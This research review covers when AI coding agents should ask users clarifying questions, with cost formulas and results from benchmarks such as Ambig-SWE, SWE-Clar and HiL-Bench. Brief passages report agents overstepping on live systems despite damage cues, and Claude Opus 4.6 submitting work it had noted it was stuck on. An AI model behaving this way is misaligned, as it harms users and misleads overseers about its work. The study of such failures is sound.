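Now suppose the harness takes a snapshot before the agent starts on the accounts. If the guess is wrong, the owner rewinds the run and the agent tries again, which loses 20 minutes instead of 50. On average, guessing now loses 0.3 × 20 = 6 minutes, while asking an owner who is wrong one time in ten loses 5 + 0.1 × 20 = 7 minutes, so the agent should guess.

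The snapshot weakens the case for asking because a question still takes 5 minutes but now prevents a smaller loss. With this owner, asking is worthwhile only if a wrong guess would lose more than c/(p − e), which is 25 minutes. If an agent is laying out a page that the owner will look at anyway, it may do better to build one version and show it than to ask about the design first.

The 20-minute figure applies only if somebody notices the mistake while a rewind can still repair it. That is unlikely for "inactive accounts", where all the tests pass and the job runs every night. Suppose the owner catches nine mistakes in ten before the job runs, and a missed one takes 600 minutes of restoring backups and writing to customers. The average time lost to a wrong guess is then 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 600 = 78 minutes. This is more than the first calculation gave for a wrong guess without a snapshot, because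 that calculation left out the chance that nobody would notice.

| Situation | Cost of a wrong guess | Expected cost of guessing | Expected cost of asking | Ask if p is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No snapshot, owner always right | 50 | 15 | 5 | 0.10 |
| No snapshot, owner wrong one time in ten | 50 | 15 | 10 | 0.20 |
| Snapshot, owner always right | 20 | 6 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Snapshot, owner wrong one time in ten | 20 | 6 | 7 | 0.35 |
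| Same, but one mistake in ten goes unnoticed | 78 | 23.4 | 12.8 | 0.16 |

With a 600-minute penalty for a missed mistake, guessing is better than asking only if the owner catches more than 99% of mistakes in time.

If the action is irreversible, the snapshot doesn't reduce L. As L grows, c/L approaches zero and the break-even probability approaches e. For a loss of 5,000 minutes, the break-even probability is 0.101. The owner's 5 minutes then hardly matter, and the agent should ask whenever the owner is more likely to be right. But even after asking, the expected loss from the owner's mistakes is 500 minutes. This is a good reason to make the action reversible if possible, for example by archiving the accounts for a month before deleting them, or to have a second person confirm it.

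### What a late answer can still change

These calculations assume that the agent asks before it starts the work. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, propose a simple model of how the value of an answer falls as a run goes on:

```
VOI_d(t) ≤ VOI_d(0) · (1 − C_d(t))
```

The letter d stands for the kind of missing information, which may be the goal, an input, a constraint or background context. VOI_d(0) is the value of an answer at the start of the run, and VOI_d(t) is its value at a later point t. C_d(t) is the agent's commitment, the fraction of its actions up to t that causally depend on the missing information.

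The checkpoint record for "inactive accounts" lists five pieces of work that depend on the answer. A reliable answer was worth 15 minutes at the start. If the five pieces count equally and the agent has finished three, commitment is 0.6 and the answer is worth at most 6 minutes. After four pieces, it is worth at most 3 minutes, which is less than the 5 minutes it takes to ask.

This example measures commitment as the share of the dependent work already done, which differs slightly from the published definition. Taken literally, the published definition would set commitment to 1 after the agent's first action if that action depends on the answer, because all of its actions so far would depend on it. The answer would then be worth nothing, even though nearly the whole run is still to come.

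The model also assumes that "committed actions cannot be undone", which is usually false for file edits because a snapshot or Git can undo them. Suppose the owner's answer arrives after the agent has finished all five pieces but before the nightly job runs. The formula gives the answer no value, although acting on the answer could still save every account. Once the job has deleted the accounts, the formula is about right. So the model describes effects outside the project folder better than changes to code.

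The formula gives only an upper limit. Gulati and colleagues point out that the value may fall faster if fitting the new information into half-finished work takes more effort than the information saves. They expected commitment to grow fastest when the goal or context is missing, because an early choice of approach affects all later work. They expected it to grow more evenly when an input is missing, because only some steps use that input. Their experiments supported only part of this prediction.

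An agent can also ask too early. Asking about the inactivity period at the start would have taken 5 minutes and saved nothing, because the answer is in the settings file. The best time to ask is usually after the agent has read the relevant files and before it makes the first edit that depends on the answer.

### Letting a language model estimate the value

To apply the theory, an agent needs a list of possible questions, a probability for each answer and a measure of how good the result would be. The worked example took these as given, but three groups of researchers have tried to get them from data or from the model itself.

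In *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, Rao and Daumé (2018) used about 77,000 posts from three technical help forums on StackExchange, each paired with a clarifying question from another user and the answer to it. For a given post, their program found ten similar posts and took the questions people had asked there as candidates. It then scored each candidate by the average usefulness of its possible answers, weighted by how likely each answer was. In one of their examples, a user asks for help with environment variables on Ubuntu. It makes sense to ask which version of Ubuntu they have, but not who made their wifi card, because no answer about the card would help.

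Rao and Daumé tested the program on 500 posts, with two experts judging each. Its top-ranked question was the favourite of at least one expert 27.7% of the time. The figure was 25.2% for a neural network of the same size, trained on the same posts, questions and answers but without the value-of-information formula, and 17.5% for random choice. The candidate questions came from ten similar posts, which always included the original, so the question its author had received was among them. When they removed that question, they found no statistically significant difference between the neural models. The formula therefore seems to have helped only a little. The experts seldom agreed on the best question, but one expert's favourite was usually acceptable to the other, which suggests that an agent needs to find a good question, not necessarily the best one.

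An agent can use Rao and Daumé's scores to rank questions, but not to decide whether to ask one. The scores measure how much more complete an answer would make the post, and leave out the burden of asking and the consequences of getting the task wrong.

*Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for choosing questions by information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty. The model reasons explicitly about the solutions that would fit the instruction, then picks the question whose answer should narrow them down most. The paper reports that this works better than reasoning about the questions alone.

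A question with a high information gain doesn't always have a high value. If the four possible programs for "inactive accounts" are equally likely, asking what "inactive" means and asking whether to archive or delete would each rule out two, so both questions have the same information gain. But suppose that this time the owner reviews the list of accounts before the program changes them. A wrong definition of "inactive" would then waste a few minutes, while a wrong deletion would still erase the order history. If the agent can ask only one question, it should ask whether to archive or delete.

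Dong and colleagues include both the stakes and the cost of asking. In their method, the model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. For each candidate question, it predicts how the user would answer under each possibility, then re-estimates the probabilities given that answer. The agent asks the question with the highest value after subtracting its cost, then repeats the process with the user's real answer. When no question is worth its cost, the agent acts. To keep the calculation manageable, the method allows only multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions and looks only one question ahead.

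They tested the method on guessing animals, diagnosing illnesses, recommending flights and online shopping, using two 2025 models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they had tuned the alternatives for each task. In one comparison, the cost per question was the same for both tasks, but a correct diagnosis earned ten times as many points as a correct animal. The method kept asking about the illness after an agent with a fixed confidence threshold had stopped. A fixed threshold does badly here because, under the break-even formula, the right threshold depends on L, which is very different for the two tasks.

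The method did worse when the penalty for each question was high. In a game that mixed animals and diagnoses, it scored 1.38 with a penalty of 0.10 points per question, while the best alternative scored 2.28. With a penalty of 0.20 points, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked anything scored 0. An agent that asks only when it expects a net gain shouldn't do worse on average than one that never asks, as long as its probabilities are accurate. Unless this was bad luck, the model's estimates of what its questions would achieve were too high.

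None of the four tasks involved coding. Dong and colleagues also supplied the candidate questions and possible final actions, which a coding agent has to think of itself. They gave every question the same penalty, which they acknowledge is a simplification.

### Asking for help when a mistake is final

Average results are a poor guide when a single mistake can do irreparable harm, and an agent that makes thousands of decisions may run a small risk each time. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that faces a long series of situations and can act or ask a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, defined as any irreparable harm, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities. With a 1-in-1,000 risk at each step, the chance of completing 5,000 steps without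 catastrophe is under 1%.

Their first theorem is a negative result about an agent that asks less and less often, so that the share of steps with a question falls towards zero. In the worst case, its regret (the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own) approaches 1 as the number of steps grows, which means the agent is almost certain to meet a catastrophe that the mentor is certain to avoid. This happens because what the agent learns in one kind of situation may be no help in another, so it has to guess wherever it hasn't asked.

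Their second theorem shows that, under certain conditions, an algorithm's regret and the share of steps on which it asks a question can both approach zero. The algorithm gives more weight to policies that have agreed with the mentor so far. It asks occasionally at random, and whenever the current situation is too far from any in which the mentor took the action it is considering. Gulati and colleagues describe only the first theorem when they cite this work as proof that agents must keep asking at a constant rate or risk catastrophe.

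The second theorem needs several conditions:

- The mentor's action in one situation must be nearly as safe in a similar one.
- The agent must know a class of policies that includes the mentor's.
- That class must be simple enough to learn. Technically, it needs a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension with situations that an adversary can't choose too precisely. Both dimensions measure how many different patterns of behaviour a class can produce.

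The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so it means little unless the mentor is almost always safe.

It is hard to say whether a coding agent meets these conditions. Two companies may both ask for the removal of inactive accounts and mean opposite things, so similar wording doesn't make two situations similar in the sense the theorem needs. The theorem requires only that some suitable measure of similarity exists, but nobody has shown that one does for software projects. The rate of questions may also fall very slowly, depending on how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the theorem allows about 100,000 questions in a million steps if it takes one number, and about 720,000 if it takes ten. These are upper limits, and an agent might need far fewer questions, but limits this high don't guarantee much relief for the person answering.

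Plaut and colleagues leave open the case closest to a long coding run, where the agent has only one attempt, must do the task well, and can take actions that permanently change what it can do later.

### If the agent's probabilities are wrong

One objection is that a language model's estimate of p may be badly wrong. Dong and colleagues found the models' probabilities reasonably accurate for animals but less so for medical diagnosis, and their results give no reason to think a model would judge an owner's wishes any better.

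The objection matters less when the estimate is far from the break-even point. If the threshold is 0.2, the agent asks whether it puts p at 0.3 or at 0.6. Near the threshold, a wrong choice wastes little time. If the agent puts p at 0.15 when it is really 0.25, it guesses and loses an expected 12.5 minutes, when asking would have taken 10.

Overconfidence does more harm as L grows, whereas a needless question to a reliable owner wastes at most 5 minutes. If L is 600 minutes and the true p is 0.3, an overconfident agent that guesses loses 175 more minutes on average than it would by asking. A harness can allow for this by lowering the threshold for asking when L is large. It can also skip the estimate in some cases, by always asking before an irreversible action and never asking about something the owner can change in seconds.

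It may also be possible to measure p from the checkpoint record, which holds both the agent's recommendations and the owner's answers. If the owner rejected 12 of the last 40 recommendations, 0.3 is a better estimate of p for similar questions than one based on the model's reported confidence. But the record leaves out the cases where the agent was confident enough to guess instead of asking, and those are where overconfidence would show.

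Adjusting the estimate does not help an agent that has never considered purchases, because it will put p close to zero, and by the formula it should guess. Experiments are needed to show how often models miss such gaps. A fixed rule, such as always asking before a job deletes live records, will at least stop the run. But the owner may then see only a request to approve deleting inactive accounts, which is what they think they asked for.

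## Experiments on whether asking recovers lost performance

Several research groups have given agents incomplete instructions and compared how often the agents succeed with and without the chance to ask questions.

### Three runs of the same task

The experiments start from a task with complete instructions and a set of tests that decide whether the finished work is right. The researchers take some information out of the instructions. They give the complete version to a simulated user, a language model that answers the agent's questions, and then run the agent under three conditions:

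1. The agent gets the incomplete instructions and can't ask anything.
2. It gets the same instructions and can question the simulated user.
3. It gets the complete instructions from the start.

For "inactive accounts", the complete version would include the owner's two answers, and the tests would check both. The first and third conditions together show how much the missing information matters. The second shows how much of that loss questions can recover:

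```
share of gap closed = (with questions − without) / (complete − without)
```

Suppose an agent solves 30% of tasks without asking questions, 40% when it asks them, and 50% with complete instructions. Asking questions could be reported as closing half of the 20-point gap, raising the success rate by a third, or bringing the agent to 80% of its performance with complete instructions. Researchers use all three measures, so figures from different experiments often have to be converted before they can be compared.

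These experiments estimate how much answers reduce the chance of a wrong result in the break-even formula, but they leave out the time a person spends answering.

### GitHub issues with the details removed

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran an early version of this experiment on 500 GitHub issues (bug reports and change requests) from 12 Python projects. Human reviewers had already judged these issues detailed enough to solve. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrote each issue as a summary that described the general problem but left out the details a programmer would need to fix it. GPT-4o also played the person who had reported the issue, with access to the original text, the developers' discussion and the names of the files to change. If the agent asked about anything else, GPT-4o replied that it didn't have that information.

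The instructions told the agents that the user had hidden details, which they had to find out in at most three exchanges. Without such an instruction, the models almost never asked, and Qwen 3 Coder needed a separate step in which it could only ask questions. The experiment therefore measures how much answers help when something makes the agent ask, such as a harness with a fixed rule.

In *Ambig-SWE* (ICLR 2026), all six models solved more issues when they asked questions than when they did not, but fewer than with complete instructions. The largest gain over the runs without questions was 74%. With questions, Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its performance with complete instructions, Deepseek-v2 reached 59%, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80%, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89%. These four figures are percentages of each model's performance with complete instructions, not of the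 gap between that and its performance without questions, although one summary in the paper describes the 80% figure as a share of the gap. Newer models have since superseded all six.

The paper also compares two groups of issues in which the agent asked questions. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 37.94% of issues when it did not obtain the names of the files to change and 59.52% when it did. It obtained them in 9% of issues. This difference does not measure the effect of asking, although people sometimes quote it that way. The agent itself chose when to ask for file names, so the two groups may have differed in other ways too. Qwen 3 Coder did slightly worse when it had the file names (52.38% against 55.43%). In its transcripts, it receives the names and then searches the project for the same files anyway.

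The absolute success rates for the two newest models, Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 Coder, are uncertain. The breakdown by file names implies that they solved about 62% and 55% of issues, respectively, when they could ask questions, but another passage gives 46% and 41.8%. The issues are public, so the models may also have seen the fixes during training. A model that remembers a fix gains less from asking, which would make questions look less useful than they would be in a private project.

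### Commissions from Upwork

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on tasks closer to the owner's. The researchers, several of whom work for Upwork, built 100 tasks from software jobs on that freelance marketplace that had each paid at least $4,000. Playing the freelancer, the agent receives an incomplete request and some starter files, questions a simulated client for as long as it chooses, and then builds the software without further help. It passes a task only if the software passes every test.

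The nine models passed between 39% and 67% of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra did best at 67% (95% confidence interval 58% to 76%), followed by Claude Opus 5 at 63%. Li and colleagues ran all three conditions only for the two cheapest models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash. They also recorded how many individual requirements each model met, and those results differ from the task pass rates.

| Model and measure | No questions | With questions | Complete requirements | Share of gap closed |
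| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, whole tasks | 6% | 49% | 75% | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, single requirements | 37.5% | 82.7% | 93.2% | 81% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, whole tasks | 5% | 39% | 71% | 52% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, single requirements | 36.0% | 77.8% | 91.1% | 76% |

On whole tasks, asking questions recovered 43 of the 69 points between Luna's score with no questions and its score with complete requirements. For Flash, it recovered 34 of 66. The share recovered is higher when requirements are scored individually, because a task has about five requirements on average and fails if any one of them fails. Whole-task scores are the better guide for the "inactive accounts" case, since archiving correctly is little help if the job archives the wrong accounts.

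Nobody has measured what share of the lost performance GPT-6 Astra recovers by asking questions. It may ask better questions, but it may also guess better without asking. Luna passed 75% of the tasks with complete requirements, while Astra passed 67% when it had to ask questions. With 100 tasks, that difference could be chance. Still, complete requirements let Luna, which costs about ten cents a task, roughly match Astra, which costs over five dollars a task.

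The agents lost performance at several points, and the largest loss seems to have come from questions they never asked. Excluding a few unusually short or long conversations, the client had fully disclosed only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the request, depending on the model, by the time the agents chose to stop asking. The agents could work out some of the rest from the starter files.

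The agents also misunderstood some of what they were told. Li and colleagues quizzed each agent in a separate run that started from the same conversation, so that the questions couldn't give the agent hints while it was building. On requirements the client had fully disclosed, the models answered 2.8% to 6.4% of the questions wrongly and another 2.4% to 14.9% incompletely.

An agent can also understand a requirement and still write code that breaks it, which happened with 6% to 8% of all requirements. In one task, Luna correctly explained that the program should report an error for malformed historical data but return an empty result for a valid, empty history. Its code first converted the data to a list, which turned an invalid empty input into a valid one, so the program never reported the error. Only a test or a reviewer will catch this kind of mistake, because the agent already has the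 requirement that a checkpoint would supply.

GPT-6 Astra, which ranked first, had also extracted the requirements from the original conversations and helped write the tests. That involvement may partly explain its lead over the other models, although two human reviewers checked the tasks. The three-condition results are more reliable because they compare each model with itself.

### When the missing detail matters

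Pu and colleagues tested whether questions help even when the agent could manage without the answer. They used a language model to find removable pieces of information in tasks from three existing benchmarks, deleted one or two pieces at a time, and ran agents several times on each variant. They called a variant "outcome-critical" if every attempt failed, "divergent" if some attempts succeeded and the results varied, and "benign" if all succeeded in the same way. They discarded deletions that produced a different task, such as shortening "users between the age of 18-34" to "users". That left 285 variants, of which 121 were outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign.

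Each cell below gives three success rates, in this order: with complete instructions, with incomplete instructions and no questions, and with incomplete instructions and questions. A model succeeds if at least one of its three attempts succeeds.

| Model | MCP-Atlas (tool use) | TheAgentCompany (office work) | SWE-Bench Pro (code repair) | Code-repair runs with a question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
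| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 / 47 / 78 | 62 / 32 / 39 | No result | No result |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 / 39 / 71 | 54 / 29 / 35 | 96 / 79 / 79 | 11% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 / 42 / 74 | 62 / 34 / 40 | 88 / 69 / 91 | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 / 46 / 72 | 54 / 32 / 37 | 93 / 69 / 73 | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 / 44 / 65 | 69 / 32 / 36 | 87 / 73 / 72 | 0% |

On code repair, only the model that often asked questions gained much. Gemini 3 Flash had the same question tool as GPT-5.2 but never used it. Adding such a tool to a harness may therefore bring no benefit if the model decides when to use it.

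GPT-5.2's gain came entirely from the 31 outcome-critical code variants. It solved none of them when it couldn't ask questions and 71% when it could, compared with 72% when it had complete instructions. It solved all of the other 69 variants whether or not it could ask. On the 20 benign variants in MCP-Atlas, its success rate fell from 95% to 85% when it could ask, a difference of two variants that could be chance.

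The clean split between 0 of 31 and 69 of 69 suggests that Pu and colleagues had sorted the code variants by GPT-5.2's own runs. If so, some failures may have been bad luck, and a second attempt would have gone better even without an answer. Luck probably played a small part, though, because none of the other 69 got worse on the second attempt. The other three models solved between 26% and 45% of the "critical" variants without asking, so one agent may be able to guess missing information that stops another.

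In TheAgentCompany, a simulated workplace, asking questions recovered on average only 7 of the 36 points lost. The task variants tested came from just 13 tasks, and the agents often failed those tasks even with complete instructions, since an answer can't help with a step the agent is unable to carry out.

Pu and colleagues also varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the user in MCP-Atlas. Over 300 runs, it asked 124 questions when told the user was a busy executive, and its score for partial progress rose by 16.7 points. When told the user was waiting to help, it asked 266 questions and the score rose by 25.6 points. The 142 additional questions came with a further gain of 8.9 points, about half the gain that came with the first 124. This fits the break-even rule, although the experiment assigned no penalty to interruptions.

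### Requirements that arrive one at a time

*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) found that agents can do badly even when the user is supposed to tell them everything eventually. Its simulated user begins with a vague request, inspects the agent's work and adds requirements one at a time. Over 75 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 50.7% with complete instructions to 26.7% with the simulated user, and GPT-5.5's fell from 48.0% to 24.7%. The score of the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell only from 21.3% to 18.8%.

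This result shows that receiving information in pieces isn't the same as having it all at the start. It doesn't contradict the gains in SWE-Clar, because the experiment didn't test agents that got no answers, and those might have done far worse. A model classified the causes of 287 failed runs, attributing about a third to programming errors and another third to requirements that the agent had been given earlier but never carried out. Misread requirements and bad assumptions made up about 14%. In about 12%, the simulated user had never mentioned the requirement, and in the rest, new work broke something that had been right.

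An owner who answers a question at noon will expect the agent to still follow that answer at five o'clock, but after hundreds more steps the agent may have forgotten it. The harness should therefore keep every answer in the checkpoint record, give the agent the whole list again before it finishes, and have it check the code against each entry.

*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao et al., 2026) studied corrections instead of questions. It reconstructed 109 tasks from 11,260 recorded sessions between people and coding agents. A simulated user steps in when the agent's work warrants it, based on what the real user objected to or added. The strongest of seven models, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 63% of runs and needed an average of 1.38 corrections per run. The weakest, MiniMax-2.7, passed 40% and needed 2.17. This suggests people have to step in less often as models improve. But the experiment doesn't show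 how well either model would have done without corrections, and a user who corrects finished work must first notice the mistake.

In *ICAE-Bench* (2026), agents built 480 projects from scratch in 12 programming languages and could ask a simulated user about hidden constraints. They usually reproduced the visible behaviour but struggled with hidden constraints and boundary cases. This agrees with SWE-Clar's finding that agents stop asking while much of the information is still missing.

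### How simulated users differ from an owner

A simulated user answers at once, never tires of questions and has the complete specification. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test of agents that use tools while talking to a user. The simulators were too cooperative and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity, and agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The τ-bench tasks didn't involve coding, but *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators on coding and writing and also found a large difference between simulated and real users.

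SWE-Together does offer some evidence that simulated users resemble real ones. Four people compared simulated sessions with real ones and picked the simulated user as the real one 46% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. But a simulator can write like a real user and still know more than a real user would. Whether an answer helps the agent depends on its being correct, which people don't check when they are judging the style of a conversation.

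SWE-Clar gives a rough idea of how often answers are wrong. A second model reviewed each of the client's 4,418 replies before the agent saw it and sent back 561, of which about 300 were wrong. Even with the full requirements, the client therefore made mistakes in at least 7% of its first drafts, close to the 10% error rate invented for the owner in the worked example. Review reduced these errors to about 58. An owner answering between meetings has no written specification and no reviewer. Since the measured gains come from mostly correct answers, gains from a real checkpoint should be smaller.

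The number of questions a person is willing to answer also matters. Agents in SWE-Clar could ask an unlimited number, whereas at a checkpoint a busy person gets one or a few narrow questions. That may be enough when only one or two details are missing. In MCP-Atlas, agents that asked anything usually asked one or two questions per run, and the five models closed between 43% and 67% of the gap. A vague task with five open requirements needs something closer to an interview than a single question in the middle of the run.

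Simulated answers arrive immediately, so the experiments also leave out the problems that waiting can cause. They don't measure how much of an answer's value would remain after a two-hour pause.

Results also depend on which simulated user the researchers choose. When Raghavendra and colleagues changed the model simulating the user, Claude Opus 4.8's success rate rose from 22.7% to 30.7%, a larger change than many of the differences between agents. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) built a simulator from 89 recorded coding sessions and let 16 people replay their own sessions with different models. Fourteen then changed their ranking of the models. A company deciding how its agents should ask questions would learn more from replaying its own staff's sessions than from a published average.

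### Gaps that researchers make on purpose

Most of these experiments make instructions incomplete by removing information from them. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their summaries with issues that reviewers had judged vague as originally written. The originally vague issues contained more code, error messages and steps for reproducing the problem. Because people who write incomplete instructions tend to leave more clues than the summaries did, both the loss from missing information and the gain from asking are probably smaller in ordinary work.

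Deliberate gaps can also be easier to spot than ambiguous wording. In one of Pu and colleagues' examples, an instruction to make sure that cell values are "horizontally centered in their cells" is cut to say only that they "are in their cells". An agent can see that a word is missing there, whereas "Remove inactive accounts" reads as a complete sentence. When the researchers replaced details with vague wording instead of deleting them, Gemini 3 Flash's success rate was 19.2%, compared with 29.6% after deletion. They suggest that vague wording leads agents to make wrong assumptions with confidence. But all 285 published variants use deletion, and Pu and colleagues leave ambiguous instructions out of their experiments. A checkpoint that relies on the agent to notice the problem may therefore recover less than their results suggest when the problem is a word like "inactive".

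When a researcher deletes a sentence, there is always a right answer to recover, but the owner of a real project may never have thought about the question. SWE-Clar comes closer to this situation because its requests come from real clients who left things out. Even there, the simulated client answers from requirements that the real client had settled by the end of the job, and Li and colleagues excluded design work that was hard to test objectively. If the owner hasn't decided what "inactive" means, the checkpoint has to help them decide by showing what each option would do to the accounts. None of these experiments tests how well an agent does that.

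### Questions asked before the work begins

The agents in SWE-Clar had to ask all their questions before writing any code. Li and colleagues chose this rule because clients may not be available throughout a long project. Every answer therefore arrived before the agent had built anything on a wrong assumption. The rule also meant the experiment didn't cover missing information that an agent would discover only while coding.

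The 62% and 52% results therefore apply to something like a thorough plan review. Pu and colleagues' experiment, where agents could ask at any point, is the closest test of asking mid-run. Its benefit on code depended on whether the model asked at all. When Li and colleagues also let Luna and Flash ask during coding, both passed fewer tasks than when they asked all their questions before coding, so the gains from an early interview may not carry over to a question halfway through.

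## Experiments on spotting the gap and wording the question

A willing user can help only if the agent asks, and asking well takes three steps. The agent has to notice that the instruction leaves a decision open, confirm that the project's files don't settle it, and ask a question that a person can answer quickly. In the "inactive accounts" run, the agent could fail at the first step by not considering purchases. It could fail at the second by asking for the inactivity period, which is in the settings file, and at the third by asking the owner to "clarify the requirements".

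### Telling complete instructions from incomplete ones

In Ambig-SWE, Vijayvargiya and colleagues also tested the first step on its own. They gave each agent either an original GitHub issue or a shortened summary of it, and recorded whether the agent asked the simulated user anything in its first three turns. Ideally, the agent would ask about every summary and none of the originals. An agent that always or never asks scores about 50%.

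The test was repeated with three different instructions. The neutral one told the agent it could ask questions if anything was unclear, the moderate one told it to check carefully that it had all the necessary information, and the strong one told it that asking was critical to success.

| Model | Accuracy, neutral instruction | Best accuracy | Needless questions at best | Missed gaps at best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
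| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 89% (strong) | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 84% (moderate) | 24% | 9% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 69% | 69% (neutral) | 30% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% | 63% (strong) | 6% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 52% (strong) | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 50% (all three) | 0% | 100% |

The 89% and 84% are each model's best result out of three, and a developer wouldn't know in advance which instruction to use. Stronger encouragement made Deepseek ask less and miss 94% of the gaps, while Llama asked about nearly everything.

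The test also used roughly equal numbers of complete and incomplete issues. If only one task in ten had a gap, then at the rates in the table, about three quarters of Sonnet 4's interruptions would be justified, but only about 30% of Sonnet 3.5's. The summaries were visibly shorter and vaguer than the originals, so these gaps were unusually easy to spot.

Newer models also need more than gentle encouragement to ask questions. In Pu and colleagues' code-repair runs, most models rarely did so, even though their instructions stressed precision and mentioned the question tool.

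### Gaps that appear during the work

Many gaps don't show in the instruction at all. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, built 300 tasks around such gaps, half of them code repair and half database queries. Human annotators planted three to five "blockers" in each task:

- Missing information (42% of blockers), such as a query about "quick pit stops" that doesn't define quick.
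- Ambiguous requests (36%), such as handling part of a version number "appropriately" when several ways of doing so would be consistent.
- Contradictions (22%), such as a request for statistics on northern California schools that names southern ones.

The answers were not in the files. The researchers kept a task only if their reference models almost never solved it without asking and at least one model nearly always solved it when given every answer.

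The agent asks through a tool called ask_human. Behind it, a language model compares the question with the task's list of blockers. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the stored answer, and otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". The score, Ask-F1, penalises both needless questions and missed blockers:

```
precision = relevant questions / all questions
recall    = blockers resolved / all blockers
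Ask-F1    = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

An agent that resolves four of five blockers by asking 50 questions has 80% recall but 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. In the results below, a model passes a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Model | Passed, complete instructions | Passed, with questions | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
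| Database queries | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Code repair | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
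| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

On code repair, no model found more than 36% of the blockers. The GPT models asked few questions, but more than half were relevant. Claude Opus 4.6 found more blockers than the GPT models, but about three quarters of its questions on code were irrelevant.

An agent has to resolve every blocker to pass, so the pass rates make the problem look worse than it would be in a task with a single gap. An agent with an independent 60% chance of finding each of four blockers would find all four only 13% of the time. Recall is the better guide to whether an agent would notice the two meanings of "inactive".

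Agents found most of the blockers only by working on the task. When Claude Opus 4.6 had the description of a database task but couldn't inspect the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. In the accounts example, too, the agent has to see that purchases are in a separate table before the second meaning becomes obvious.

An agent may also notice a problem and still not ask about it. Trinh and colleagues had a language model classify more than 3,600 failed runs by cause. In 45% of the failures that the classifier put under "alignment", Claude Opus 4.6 had written in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. A harness could search the reasoning for such statements and pause the run when it finds one. That wouldn't help with the GPT models, which mostly acted on wrong beliefs without expressing doubt.

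Under the break-even rule, agents should ask more readily when a mistake would do more damage. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested whether they do, using 69 families of tasks in operating live systems, each based on a real incident. The instructions varied in how clearly they stated the intent and target, and in how much damage they suggested a mistake could do. Across five configurations of Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, the cues about damage had only a weak effect on whether agents overstepped. This supports a fixed rule for irreversible actions, since the agents didn't reliably become more careful by themselves.

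### Giving detection to a second agent

An agent in the middle of a repair may be too committed to its plan to question it. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) therefore splits the work between two agents. The main agent explores the project and edits the code. An intent agent follows the history of the run, looks for missing information and decides when the user's input is needed. With both agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair resolved 69.40% of tasks on a version of SWE-bench Verified with details removed, compared with 61.20% for a single agent that did both jobs.

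The agent resolved 54.80% of tasks without asking questions and 70.40% with complete instructions, according to a blog article about the study, *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026). By those figures, the single agent closed 41% of the gap between the two, and the pair closed 94%.

According to the same article, the pair asked questions on 68.8% of tasks, about three per task. On the remaining tasks, it did about as well as the agent that never asked (76.92% against 77.56%), so it mostly avoided asking when it didn't need help. A pair using another model, Kimi K2.6, also resolved 69.40%, but it asked questions on 87% of tasks and asked more than three times as many in total. The revised abstract of *Ask or Assume?* confirms the 69.40% for both proprietary and open-weight models, but the baselines and question counts come only from the article.

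A separate detector has to monitor the agent's run as well as check the instruction. The coding assistant in *Curiosity by Design* (2025) uses a trained classifier to decide whether a prompt is clear enough, and asks a question first if it isn't. Because the classifier checks only the prompt, it can't catch a gap that appears later, such as when the agent opens a database.

### Asking where programs disagree

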